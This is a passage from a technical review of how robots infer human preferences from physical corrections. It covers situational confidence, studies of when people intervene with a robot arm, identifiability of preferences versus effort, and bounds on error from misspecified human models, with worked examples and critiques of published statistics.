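5. It sets the slope with respect to β to zero, which gives the estimate

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

The estimate of β is high when the person used little more effort than necessary. In a longer 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues call it *situational confidence*, because β now describes how far the robot should trust its own interpretation instead of how rational the person is.

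The size of β̂ means nothing by itself, since it depends on the value of λ that the designer chose. The robot therefore compares it with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. From this comparison and the change in the features, it calculates the probability g that its features explain the push, and scales the usual update:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, g\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

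If g is one, this is the standard rule of Losey and colleagues. If g is zero, the robot learns nothing from the push.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Each person pushed once per run to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them, and the robot didn't learn from the pushes. The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher for pushes aimed at an included feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for the others. It also varied widely among pushes aimed at an included feature. The researchers attribute this to differences in how well people made the correction, which would mean that β̂ partly measures physical skill.

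Another 12 people corrected the arm while it learned with either a fixed β or the new estimate. The cup was too high in two of the tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot had no feature for what the person had to correct. In those tasks, the estimate brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the person was supposed to teach (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less during learning. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimate, though they didn't think the robot understood them better overall.

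These results show that a robot should learn less from pushes it can't explain, but not that a missing feature is the only reason a push is hard to explain. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong human model. For example, they asked people to guide the arm by hand so that the cup stayed close to the table. Under the robot's reward, the best movement lowers the cup at once and keeps it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural, so the robot treated their demonstrations as noisy. It could identify the right feature clearly only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

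### Case 3: one push, two levels of confidence

Suppose the person pushes 6 newtons down and 4 sideways, and the robot has a feature only for height. Let k be 2 and λ be 1. The smallest push that lowers the mug by the same amount is 6 straight down, so

$$\lVert u\rVert^2 = 6^2+4^2 = 52 \qquad \lVert u^*\rVert^2 = 6^2 = 36 \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{2}{2\,(52-36)} = 0.0625$$

The robot sees 16 units of wasted effort and concludes that it barely understands the push.

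But a straight push is not always the easiest one for a human arm. With the elbow bent, as an earlier example showed, adding some forward force to a downward push can reduce the torque at the shoulder. A simple formula with this property is

$$\text{effort} = u_1^2 - u_1u_2 + u_2^2$$

where u₁ is the downward force and u₂ the sideways force. A push in only one direction costs the same as before, but pushing down and sideways together costs less. With u₁ fixed at 6, the effort is 36 − 6u₂ + u₂², which is lowest when u₂ is 3. The least costly push is therefore 6 down and 3 sideways, with an effort of 36 − 18 + 9 = 27. The person's actual push has an effort of 36 − 24 + 16 = 28, so

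$$\hat\beta = \frac{2}{2\,(28-27)} = 1$$

The push is the same, but the estimate is now 16 times higher. The arm formula also changes which pushes look strange:

| Push (down, sideways) | Wasted effort, standard formula | β̂ | Wasted effort, arm formula | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 6, 0 | 0 | No upper limit | 9 | 0.11 |

Under the standard formula, a push straight down is optimal. Under the arm formula, the person made an extra effort to avoid pushing sideways, perhaps because they care about the mug's sideways position. A robot with no feature for sideways position should have low confidence.

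The two estimates can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the low estimate of g from the comparison data is 0.1 and the high one is 0.9, the learning rate is 2, and the push raises closeness to the table by 0.2. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.04 with the low estimate and by 0.36 with the high one. With the low estimate, the person would have to make the correction about nine times to get the same change.

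In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot whose β̂ falls below a threshold asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person does this by moving the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. Participants in the paper's user study made ten such movements per feature with a simulated arm. With a threshold of 0.5, a robot using the standard formula would ask for a new feature after the diagonal push, even though the person only wanted the mug lower and had no new feature to teach.

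Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot ask about features it already knows. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\text{path}) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\text{path})\Bigr)$$

Each feature's β and θ appear only as a product, so a feature the person doesn't care about can't be distinguished from one they cared about but didn't manage to show. Merker and colleagues list physical difficulty and divided attention as possible reasons for not showing it. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the one it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, rewards improved slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot named the feature. They got slightly worse when it gave no explanation or only showed what it had learned.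 The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't show how well it would find that feature from people's movements.

For the diagonal push, both effort formulas give the same β̂ when the sideways force is about 1.5 newtons. They would also agree if the robot had features for both height and sideways position and judged them together, since only one push produces a given change in both. Bobu and colleagues judge each feature separately, because people often change several by accident, so their β̂ would still be low.

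Calibration could remove much of the problem. If most people push diagonally when they want the mug lower, the comparison data will contain many low values of β̂ for pushes that the robot's features explain, and the robot will learn to accept them. This makes a missing feature harder to recognise, because pushes that the features explain and pushes that they don't will have similar values of β̂. Calibration also works only while people push as they did during calibration. If the robot was calibrated with people standing, someone sitting in a chair may find a different diagonal easiest, and the robot may again mistake the mechanics of their arm for a missing feature.

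## What people do when they supervise a robot arm

The three worked cases all begin with a push, but before pushing, a person has to decide whether the robot needs correcting and when to step in. The best evidence on these decisions comes from a Yale University study in which participants stood beside a real robot arm and could take hold of it whenever they liked. The researchers didn't fit a motor-control model to their data, but their results give some idea of what such a model could explain.

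### Good robots, bad robots and 64 trials each

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a seven-jointed arm that placed coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 trials. Half the people had a competent robot, whose planned movement would have succeeded in 75% of trials, and the other half had an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. In the remaining trials, the robot was heading for either a hole of the wrong colour or a spot with no hole.

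The robot also moved in one of three ways. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early which hole the robot was heading for. *Illegible* motion started towards holes the robot didn't plan to visit. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed prepared paths, and everyone received the full payment. The arm gave way when someone pushed it. After they let go, it carried the shape to the nearest hole, keeping the shape at the angle they had left it.

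### People corrected the better robot sooner

The researchers expected people to trust a competent robot and therefore to correct it later. They found the opposite for two of the three kinds of motion:

| Motion | Time to correction, competent robot | Time to correction, incompetent robot | Path left, competent robot | Path left, incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 13.5 s | 14.3 s | 14% | 5% |
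| Legible | 13.6 s | 14.8 s | 16% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

A model of the limb can't easily explain this. The robot arm responded to pushes the same way in every condition, so a given correction took the same force whether the robot was good or bad. The delays in motor-control models, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds, are also far too short to produce a difference of about a second.

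Effort may still explain why most people waited so long. Someone who waits until the end lets the robot carry the shape most of the way and has to move it only the last few centimetres. Effort might even explain part of the difference between the robots, because a person who expects to make 48 corrections has more reason to save energy on each than one who expects to make 16. But in both cases effort would affect when people decide to push, which a model that starts when the hand touches the robot would not account for.

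The size of the effect is also uncertain. The statistical tests treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made dozens of them and some people are probably quicker to step in than others. With ten people per condition, a few impatient participants could account for much of the difference. The averages also include corrections that weren't needed, and people may time those differently.

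### Missed and unnecessary corrections

People also made mistakes about whether to step in. According to the paper, they failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's planned successes and 9.8% of the competent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases.

However, these rates don't fit the other numbers in the paper. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections. The paper's analysis of effort includes 1,411 corrections, although it counts at most one per trial.

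The numbers do fit if the paper swapped the labels on some of its rates. It also reports that 4.1% of *uncorrected trials* were failures for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. If 4.1% is actually the share of failures that people missed, they missed 59, which is 11.6% of the 509 uncorrected trials and very close to the published 11.3%. Similarly, if 2.0% is the share of corrections that were unnecessary, the total comes to about 1,409, almost exactly the number in the analysis.

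If so, the result reverses, and people missed a slightly larger share of the *competent* robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the first four trials. The large differences would mostly reflect how often each robot failed. Most of a bad robot's trials are failures, so an uncorrected trial is more likely to be a failure with the bad robot than with the competent one, even if people judge both equally well. Only the raw data could settle this, and until someone checks them, the published claims about missed and unnecessary corrections are weak evidence.

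Research on visual judgement doesn't favour either version. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous cells, notes that people usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but some experiments find the reverse. The direction can depend on whether people get feedback on their accuracy after each trial. Someone watching a robot that seldom fails could therefore become less or more likely to see a failure.

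Tiredness probably wasn't the main cause of missed corrections, because participants missed fewer in the second half of the session than in the first. This holds whichever labels are right. Tiredness is the obvious motor explanation to consider, because people had three times as many failures to correct with the incompetent robot.

### Does more effort buy more precision?

Many methods for learning from corrections assume that people trade precision against physical effort. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the two across corrections. They measured precision by how close the shape was to the right position and angle when the person let go. For effort, they added up the torque at the robot's joints over the whole correction and took the overall size of the result. They then calculated how closely the rankings of the two agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means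 perfect agreement:

| Motion | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Illegible | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.07 | 0.01 |

All six correlations are positive, and Wang and colleagues take them as support for the trade-off. But four are too small to distinguish from zero, even if every correction is treated as independent, and the largest accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. The researchers also report that the correlation for the incompetent robot was weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). This is one of eleven such comparisons they list, and a standard adjustment for that many tests raises the p-value to about 0.08.

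Even the larger correlations are hard to interpret because the effort measure adds up torque over time, so a long correction scores higher than a short one with the same torque. For example, a careful push of 4 newton-metres for four seconds scores 16, while a shove of 8 newton-metres for one second scores 8. If the careful push is also more accurate, effort will correlate with precision in the data, even though the person who pushed harder was less precise.

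This is also why the correlation neither confirms nor refutes signal-dependent noise, in which harder pushes vary more. In the example, such noise would produce a positive correlation between this measure of effort and precision. A zero or negative correlation wouldn't rule it out, because people who start far from the right hole may push for longer and still end up less accurate.

If the measure keeps the sign of each torque when summing, a push to the left followed by an equal push to the right cancels out and counts as no effort. Wang and colleagues also didn't analyse the direction of the push, although a person's strength and steadiness depend on it. Mixing corrections from different people can also create a correlation that no individual shows, for example if cautious people both push for longer and place the shape more accurately.

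The robot's behaviour after the correction may also have weakened the relationship. The robot finished placing the shape by itself, so people who noticed this had little reason to move the shape all the way to the hole. Someone who let go 3 centimetres short may have been as precise as the task required, because the correct hole only had to be the nearest one.

### Predicting when people step in

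*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), the Yale group's next paper, uses the timing of corrections as evidence. It analyses 3,585 corrections by 120 people. It cites the 2025 study as the source of its data, so the data presumably include the original 60 participants, and agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

They trained a neural network to predict, at each moment of the robot's movement, whether the person would have stepped in by then. Its inputs were seven features of the robot's motion:

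- how well its velocity matched a smooth movement towards the correct hole
- how far its position was from that smooth movement
- how directly it was heading for the hole
- how consistent its direction was from one moment to the next
- how legible its motion was
- how far it still had to go
- its "Boltzmann optimality", a measure of how efficient the path was

The comparison model used the same kind of network, with only the last feature as input. The full model was better at predicting whether and when people would step in, particularly when the data included corrections late in the movement.

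The researchers conclude that several aspects of the robot's motion affect the decision. This is plausible, but the result is weak evidence about Boltzmann rationality in general, because the comparison model measured only path length. Its score depended on whether the distance already travelled plus the shortest remaining distance to the hole had grown since the previous moment. The score is 1 when the robot heads straight for the hole and lower when it strays. A Boltzmann model can use any reward, including one built from all seven features, and the standard model of a push also includes the person's effort.

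Wang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time to see which ones mattered. Leaving out optimality made the predictions worse for all but the earliest group of corrections, so path length evidently carries information that the other features don't replace. Directness mattered mainly in the middle groups, and consistency of direction only when the last corrections were included. Removing the distance to the hole improved most of the predictions. No single feature made a large difference, perhaps because the features overlap. For example, a robot that heads the wrong way is both less direct and less efficient.

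The network's features included nothing about the person, such as how far they had to reach, how their arm was bent or how many corrections they had already made. A motor model might therefore improve the predictions, for instance if people put off corrections that require an awkward reach.

Timing also helped the robot guess where the person wanted the shape to go. The researchers combined the probability of stepping in at that moment with the probability of the initial grasp and push, for each possible goal:

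$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{correction}) \;\propto\; P(\text{time}\mid\text{goal})^{0.8}\; P(\text{start of push}\mid\text{goal})^{0.2}$$

Suppose the start of a push fits two holes equally well, but people are three times as likely to intervene at that moment if they want the left one. The robot then gives the left hole a probability of about 71% before the person has finished pushing. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, combining timing with the start of the push was more accurate than using either alone. When later corrections were included, the combination was less accurate than the start of the push alone. Timing added nothing when the robot could also use the point where the person let go, which was usually very close to the intended hole.

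### What makes a person decide

A model of intervention needs to include what the person expects the robot to do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, short for "model-based intervention learning", assume that people compare the action they would take themselves with the one they expect from the robot:

$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\bigl(Q_{\text{own}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\bigr)$$

The two Q values are the total future reward from the person's own action and from the robot's expected action. The threshold c represents the trouble of stepping in, and Φ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the person's action is worth 3, the robot's is worth 1 and c is 1, the probability that the person steps in is 84%. If they expect the robot's action to be worth 2.5 instead, the probability falls to 31%. A person who steps in chooses an action according to the Boltzmann model.

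Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this with ten people who used a game controller to take over from an arm fitting a block into a hole. Their model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network, and better than always guessing that the person would do nothing. But they adjusted the effort threshold for each task, from 3 in one simulation to 150 in another, partly because the scale of the other terms varied, so the threshold isn't a measurement of effort.

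The model also seems to predict the wrong effect of competence. The Yale participants stepped in sooner after watching the robot succeed, whereas under the model they should expect more from its next action and so be slower to step in. To fit this result, the model would need a standard that rises with how competent people think the robot is. Korkmaz and Bıyık mention two related weaknesses in their model, which assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately and ignores how they wait to see whether it will recover.

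Waiting before stepping in seems to be common. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants tended to step in after progress had stalled, and based a rule on that pattern. Under the rule, the probability of stepping in is high if the robot's prospects have improved by less than some threshold over the last few moments, and low otherwise. On data not used for fitting, the rule caught 61% of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the robot's current action was. It also raised many false alarms, since people were in control at only 17.5% of the moments it picked out. The participants used a 3D mouse with a simulated robot, so the weight and stiffness of a robot arm can't explain why they waited.

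Supervisors of a mobile robot gave similar reasons in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Novices looked for clear signs, such as the robot stopping, and some participants deliberately gave it time to recover on its own. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people said a stop command when a robot made a mistake. On average, they took 9.5 seconds when the robot's eyes displayed more information and 10.3 seconds when the eyes displayed less. People can therefore step in earlier because they understand the robot better, even when stopping it takes no arm movement.

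### Preferences before and after the correction

In a later paper, Wang and Fitzgerald used the timing and content of corrections to learn what people value. They used the same 120-person data set but kept only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's movement, because later ones leave little to compare. That left 876 corrections, so about three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth of the movement.

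The method turns each correction into two kinds of comparison. It ranks every moment before the person steps in slightly below the previous one, and it ranks the corrected path above the planned one at each of 30 points. A neural network then learns a value function that fits these comparisons, using features of the robot's motion like those in the timing study.

The comparisons from after the correction gave a better estimate of the goal than the ones from before it. The error in the robot's estimate, where zero is perfect, was 0.07 with the later comparisons and 0.16 with the earlier ones. It was 0.70 when the researchers compared only the average value of each whole path. A simple weighted sum of features did much worse than the neural network in every version, with errors of 1.6 or more. Robots that represent what a person wants as a list of feature weights may therefore estimate the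 goal poorly, although the weighted sum might have done better with other features.

The comparisons from before the correction gave the best predictions of when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the others. Using both kinds of comparison gave good results on both tasks and beat a version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values. Shuffling the order of the learned values made the timing predictions worse for five of the six methods, so the order of events matters as well as how bad they are.

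These results don't prove that people's opinion of the robot falls steadily until they step in. During training, the researchers gave the network the correct goals and adjusted the value function until those goals scored highest. The network could therefore learn to find the goal even if the assumption about falling value were only roughly true. Because every movement in the forecasting test ended in a correction, the test shows only how well the method predicts *when* someone will step in, given that they will.

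The method suits a robot that has no information about the person's arm, because people usually improve on the planned path even if they stop short when pushing is tiring or their hand shakes a little. A steady unintended pull is more of a problem because it can make part of the corrected path worse every time.

### A decision, then a movement

Motor-control models describe how a person carries out a correction. Whether and when they make one depends mostly on what they expect from the robot and how they judge its progress. A robot could therefore use one model for the decision and another for the movement. Write qₜ for the probability that someone with weights θ steps in at time t if they haven't done so already. Then

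$$P(\text{first push is } u \text{ at time } t\mid\theta) = \Bigl[\prod_{i<t}\bigl(1-q_i(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]\, q_t(\theta)\; p_t(u\mid\theta)$$

The product in brackets is the probability that the person has left the robot alone so far. The next term covers the decision to step in now. The last covers the push itself, including effort, noise, the resistance of the person's arm and the position they are aiming for.

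The decision terms allow the robot to learn from moments when nobody touches it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the person wants the mug lower. Someone who does would step in with a probability of 0.3 in any given second, and someone who doesn't would touch the arm for some other reason with a probability of 0.05. After four seconds without a push, the chance that they want the mug lower falls to

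$$\frac{0.7^4}{0.7^4+0.95^4} \approx 23\%$$

But if the robot has a poor record and people are giving it the benefit of the doubt, the 0.3 might be only 0.1. The chance after the same four seconds would then be 45%. No model of the person's arm could make this adjustment, because the arm hasn't moved yet. If the person then lowers the mug by 8 centimetres, the movement model estimates how much further they would have lowered it if doing so took no effort.

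The Yale data give some support for treating the two parts separately. How late people stepped in had almost no linear correlation with where they took hold of the robot horizontally (0.09 and 0.04 along the two axes). The correlation with height was much stronger, at −0.60, probably because the arm came down as it approached the board. Height also changes how hard it is for a person to push, so a late correction may need a different movement model from an early one.

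The parts also overlap because effort can change what people think they see. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) asked people whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Participants answered by moving their left or right hand against a robotic handle. The resistance on one hand rose to 1.8 times that on the other, so slowly that most people didn't notice. Participants became less likely to report motion in the direction that took more effort to report. They showed a smaller bias of the same kind when they answered aloud, although speaking was no harder than before. *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* extends the finding to judgements about still images.

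If the same happens with robots, someone who finds the arm tiring to lift may become less likely to notice that the mug is too low. The robot would then need to account for effort in the person's decision as well as in their movement. If it accounted for effort only in the movement, it would interpret the lack of a correction as approval.

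## Separating effort and noise from preference

To allow for effort, a robot needs to know how costly a push is for the person, and usually it has only the person's behaviour to go on. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would settle its value. The argument that preferences aren't identifiable from pushes runs as follows:

1. A push depends on what the person wants and on how their mind and body turn that into movement.
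2. The robot observes the push but not these two causes.
3. Different combinations of causes can produce exactly the same pushes.
4. Some of these combinations call for different behaviour from the robot.

If all four statements are true, more pushes can't solve the problem, and the robot needs information from elsewhere. Only the claim about identical pushes needs proof.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

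Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove for a very general case that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's goal. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's goal into actions, including the person's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the goal is.

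Suppose someone always pushes the mug down when it is more than 10 centimetres above the table. They may want it low and be good at getting what they want, want it high and always do the opposite of what would help, or have no preference and just move their arm this way. Even if a robot could predict exactly what this person would do in every situation, it couldn't rule out any of these explanations.

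Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the goal and another to the planner. The explanation with no goal is among the simplest, since it only has to describe the behaviour. They also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human biases is complicated, so a robot that selected for simplicity would choose an absurd explanation. Whatever the robot then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some goal that fits the behaviour.

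Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must interpret one another using shared assumptions about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and so is the theory that people control their arms optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

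### Two people who push alike

Some ambiguity remains even without the absurd explanations. In the Boltzmann model, β multiplies the reward, so doubling β and halving every reward weight doesn't change the model's predictions. This is mostly harmless, because the person's ranking of paths also stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a robot with the wrong β still infers the right ranking, and credit this result to their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That result assumes that the robot knows the exact probability of every action and can scale the reward freely. With only a few noisy pushes, β also determines how much each push counts relative to the robot's prior.

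Effort causes a more serious ambiguity. In the one-dimensional example, pushes have a mean of wd/(w+c) and a variance of 1/(2β(w+c)). Someone who wants the mug 12 centimetres lower, with w at 2 and c at 1, pushes it down by 8 centimetres on average. So does someone who wants it 8 centimetres lower and doesn't mind effort, with w at 3 and c at 0. Their pushes also have the same variance, so the robot can't tell the two people apart, however many pushes it observes from this starting height.

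Pushes from different starting heights can separate effort from preference. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug at 22 centimetres and two people each push it down to 14. The first wants it at 10 but stops short to save effort, while the second wants it at 14. If the robot carries the mug at 16 instead, the first person pushes it down by 4 centimetres and the second by only 2. A robot that assumes this model of effort and preference can therefore work out both the target height and the ratio of effort to preference from pushes at several heights.

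It can do so only because the model leaves out other causes. If the weight of the first person's arm adds an unnoticed centimetre to every push, the pushes become 9 and 5 centimetres. The robot fits a straight line to these two points, finds that the push would reach zero at 8.5 centimetres, and takes this as the target, although the person wants the mug at 10. Adding a bias to the model wouldn't help, because a constant bias and a lower target have the same effect on the pushes.

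### Calibrating the arm

Motor-control models suggest a way around this. Researchers can give a person a goal, such as pushing the mug to a mark 10 centimetres above the table, and measure how the results of their pushes differ from it. The robot holds these measurements fixed when it later infers a goal the person has chosen. In the example above, it would learn that the arm adds a centimetre, and subtract it.

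Calibrating with an assigned goal separates effort and noise from preference by assuming that the person adopted that goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head.

Calibration also measures effort only relative to how much a person cares about the result. Suppose a person doesn't care much about hitting the mark during calibration, so w is 1, and c is also 1. Asked to lower the mug by 12 centimetres, they push it down by 6, and the robot concludes that it should double their pushes. At home they care more, so w is 2, while c is still 1 because their arm hasn't changed. They want the mug 12 centimetres lower and push it down by 8, and the robot infers that they want 16. Paying people for accuracy during calibration doesn't solve this,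 because it measures effort in money, and nobody pays them to correct a robot at home.

Calibration is better suited to measuring the arm's noise, its steady pull and the relative effort of different directions. The balance between effort and the person's goals has to come from their corrections, for example pushes at several starting heights.

### Does a calibration carry over?

Even measurements of the arm alone may not hold in a new situation. The evidence comes from the separate experiments and calculations in earlier sections.

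| What changes | Effect on the calibration | What a robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Squared joint torque for the same downward push can rise 2.5 times when the arm is straight | Recalculate it, if a camera shows how the arm is bent |
| Tiredness | The same force costs more | Calibrate again, or estimate tiredness from the work done so far |
| Robot | Twice the stiffness makes the same displacement cost four times as much | Recalculate it from the robot's own settings |
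| Task | People stiffen their arms differently when they see less clearly or the robot moves erratically | Calibrate again in the new task |

Changes in mechanics, such as a different arm posture or a stiffer robot, are the easiest to handle because their effects can be calculated from physics. A motor model can therefore adjust to them, whereas a fitted β can't because it doesn't include posture or stiffness. Changes in how people use their arms are harder to handle because the robot would have to predict a strategy.

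Ghosal and colleagues ran a similar test for β, fitting it in simulated mazes to people with a known bias under many different rewards. For short-sighted people, the fitted value hardly depended on the reward, so a calibration on one reward would work for another. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen, it varied much more, so a calibration could fail on a new reward even when the person and the maze stayed the same.

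### How much damage a wrong model does

Calibration wouldn't have to be perfect if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the reward. Theoretical results differ on whether this is true because they rest on different assumptions.

Hong and Bhatia's worst case, in which a tiny error in the human model badly distorts the inferred reward, is artificial. The squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible, but the person's behaviour differs from the model only in a tiny range around the actions the robot saw. If the robot saw an 8-centimetre push, for example, the person's arm would have to follow the model except at pushes of almost exactly that length, and muscles don't work that way.

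Their more hopeful result is a bound on the average squared error:

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\,D$$

Here θ\* is the true set of weights and θ̃ the inferred one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. If κ is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Because the bound applies to the square of the error, D must fall to a quarter of its value to halve that limit.

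κ comes from the main assumption, *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability to curve downwards by at least κ everywhere as the candidate weights change. The mug example satisfies this if only the target is unknown and the scatter is constant. Noise that grows in proportion to force violates it. With 10% noise and an observed push of 8 centimetres, the logarithm starts to curve upwards once the intended push is longer than about 12 centimetres, because very long intended pushes are so noisy that lengthening them further hardly changes how badly they fit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of noise that a motor model would add, although the error could still be small in practice.

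Hong and Bhatia also tested their bound in simulations and with people. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave a learner a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was. This is encouraging, but the imitation also stood in for the real people, so the best model in the series was exactly right by design, and the learner had only one number to infer.

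Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and Bhatia for measuring error as the squared distance between rewards. Doubling a reward produces a large squared distance but doesn't change what the person prefers. A tiny reward is also close to its negative, even though the two rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

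The results are much worse with this measure. If the robot is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about the *dynamics* (how actions change the situation), the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which the paper calls very large. For a push, the dynamics include the mass the person has to move, the lag of their muscles and the stiffness of the robot, all of which a motor model has to estimate.

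For example, suppose a push leaves the mug at one of two neighbouring heights with equal probability, and the person values one at +1,000 and the other at −1,000. The average is zero, so a robot that assumes equal probabilities can't detect these values in the person's behaviour. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the average is 20, which could outweigh everything else. The theorem covers this case because it allows every possible reward, but nobody values mug heights this way, and a robot with three smooth features can't represent such a reward. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

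They also prove that no continuous human model guarantees a small error when the observed behaviour is slightly off. This is partly because people who barely care about something behave almost alike, even if their preferences are opposite. If a robot confuses someone who very slightly prefers the mug low with someone who very slightly prefers it high, the error is the largest possible on their error measure, although the person would hardly notice it.

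Discounting can also make people change their minds as time passes. This can happen when discounting is *hyperbolic*, as it is when Shadmehr and colleagues divide the value of a movement by 1 + γT. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefit has a reward of 30 at the step after that. With a discount of 1/(1+t), the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Similarly, someone may start a long correction to a robot and give up halfway. It isn't obvious whether the robot should follow their earlier or later preferences, and the paper proves that behaviour alone doesn't generally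 reveal the best course of action for such people.

### Cheaper ways to cope with imperfect pushes

A robot doesn't need a full motor model to allow for some of these errors. Learning about one feature at a time removes small side effects, and situational confidence reduces learning from pushes that the robot can't explain. Four other repairs deal with different parts of the problem:

| Repair | Random scatter | Scatter that grows with force | Steady pull | Stopping short |
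|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting β to each person and type of feedback | Yes, on average | No | No | No |
| Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter | Yes | If the designer supplies the noise for each push | No | No |
| Training the learning rule on simulated people | Yes | If the simulation includes it | If the simulation includes it | If the simulation includes it |
| Assuming people had fewer options | Partly | No | No | If the cause is limited strength or reach |

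Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. When simulated people were very noisy, the calibrated β gave much better inferences than leaving β at 1, and nearly as good as those from the true value. Calibration made no difference for optimistic people. It helped with short-sighted people, but the inferences were often still much worse than with a correct model of the bias.

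Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes a choice one unit of reward worse than the best, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the true reward. This is 37% when β is 1 but 0.7% when β is 5, so a robot that overestimates β will nearly rule out the true reward after a single slip.

In a study with seven people, the fitted β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made no difference to learning from comparisons between two paths, which people found easy. This supports using a separate β for each type of feedback, but the study didn't include physical corrections. A fitted β also treats the random shaking of a hand as a kind of choice, although Pitis derives the exponential from assumptions that apply only to choices.

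**Tracking uncertainty.** Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, assume that a corrected path has the features the person intended plus random noise. They then use a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, which keeps both an estimate of the weights and a measure of its uncertainty. The update looks like the usual rule, but a matrix K replaces the learning rate:

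$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + K\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

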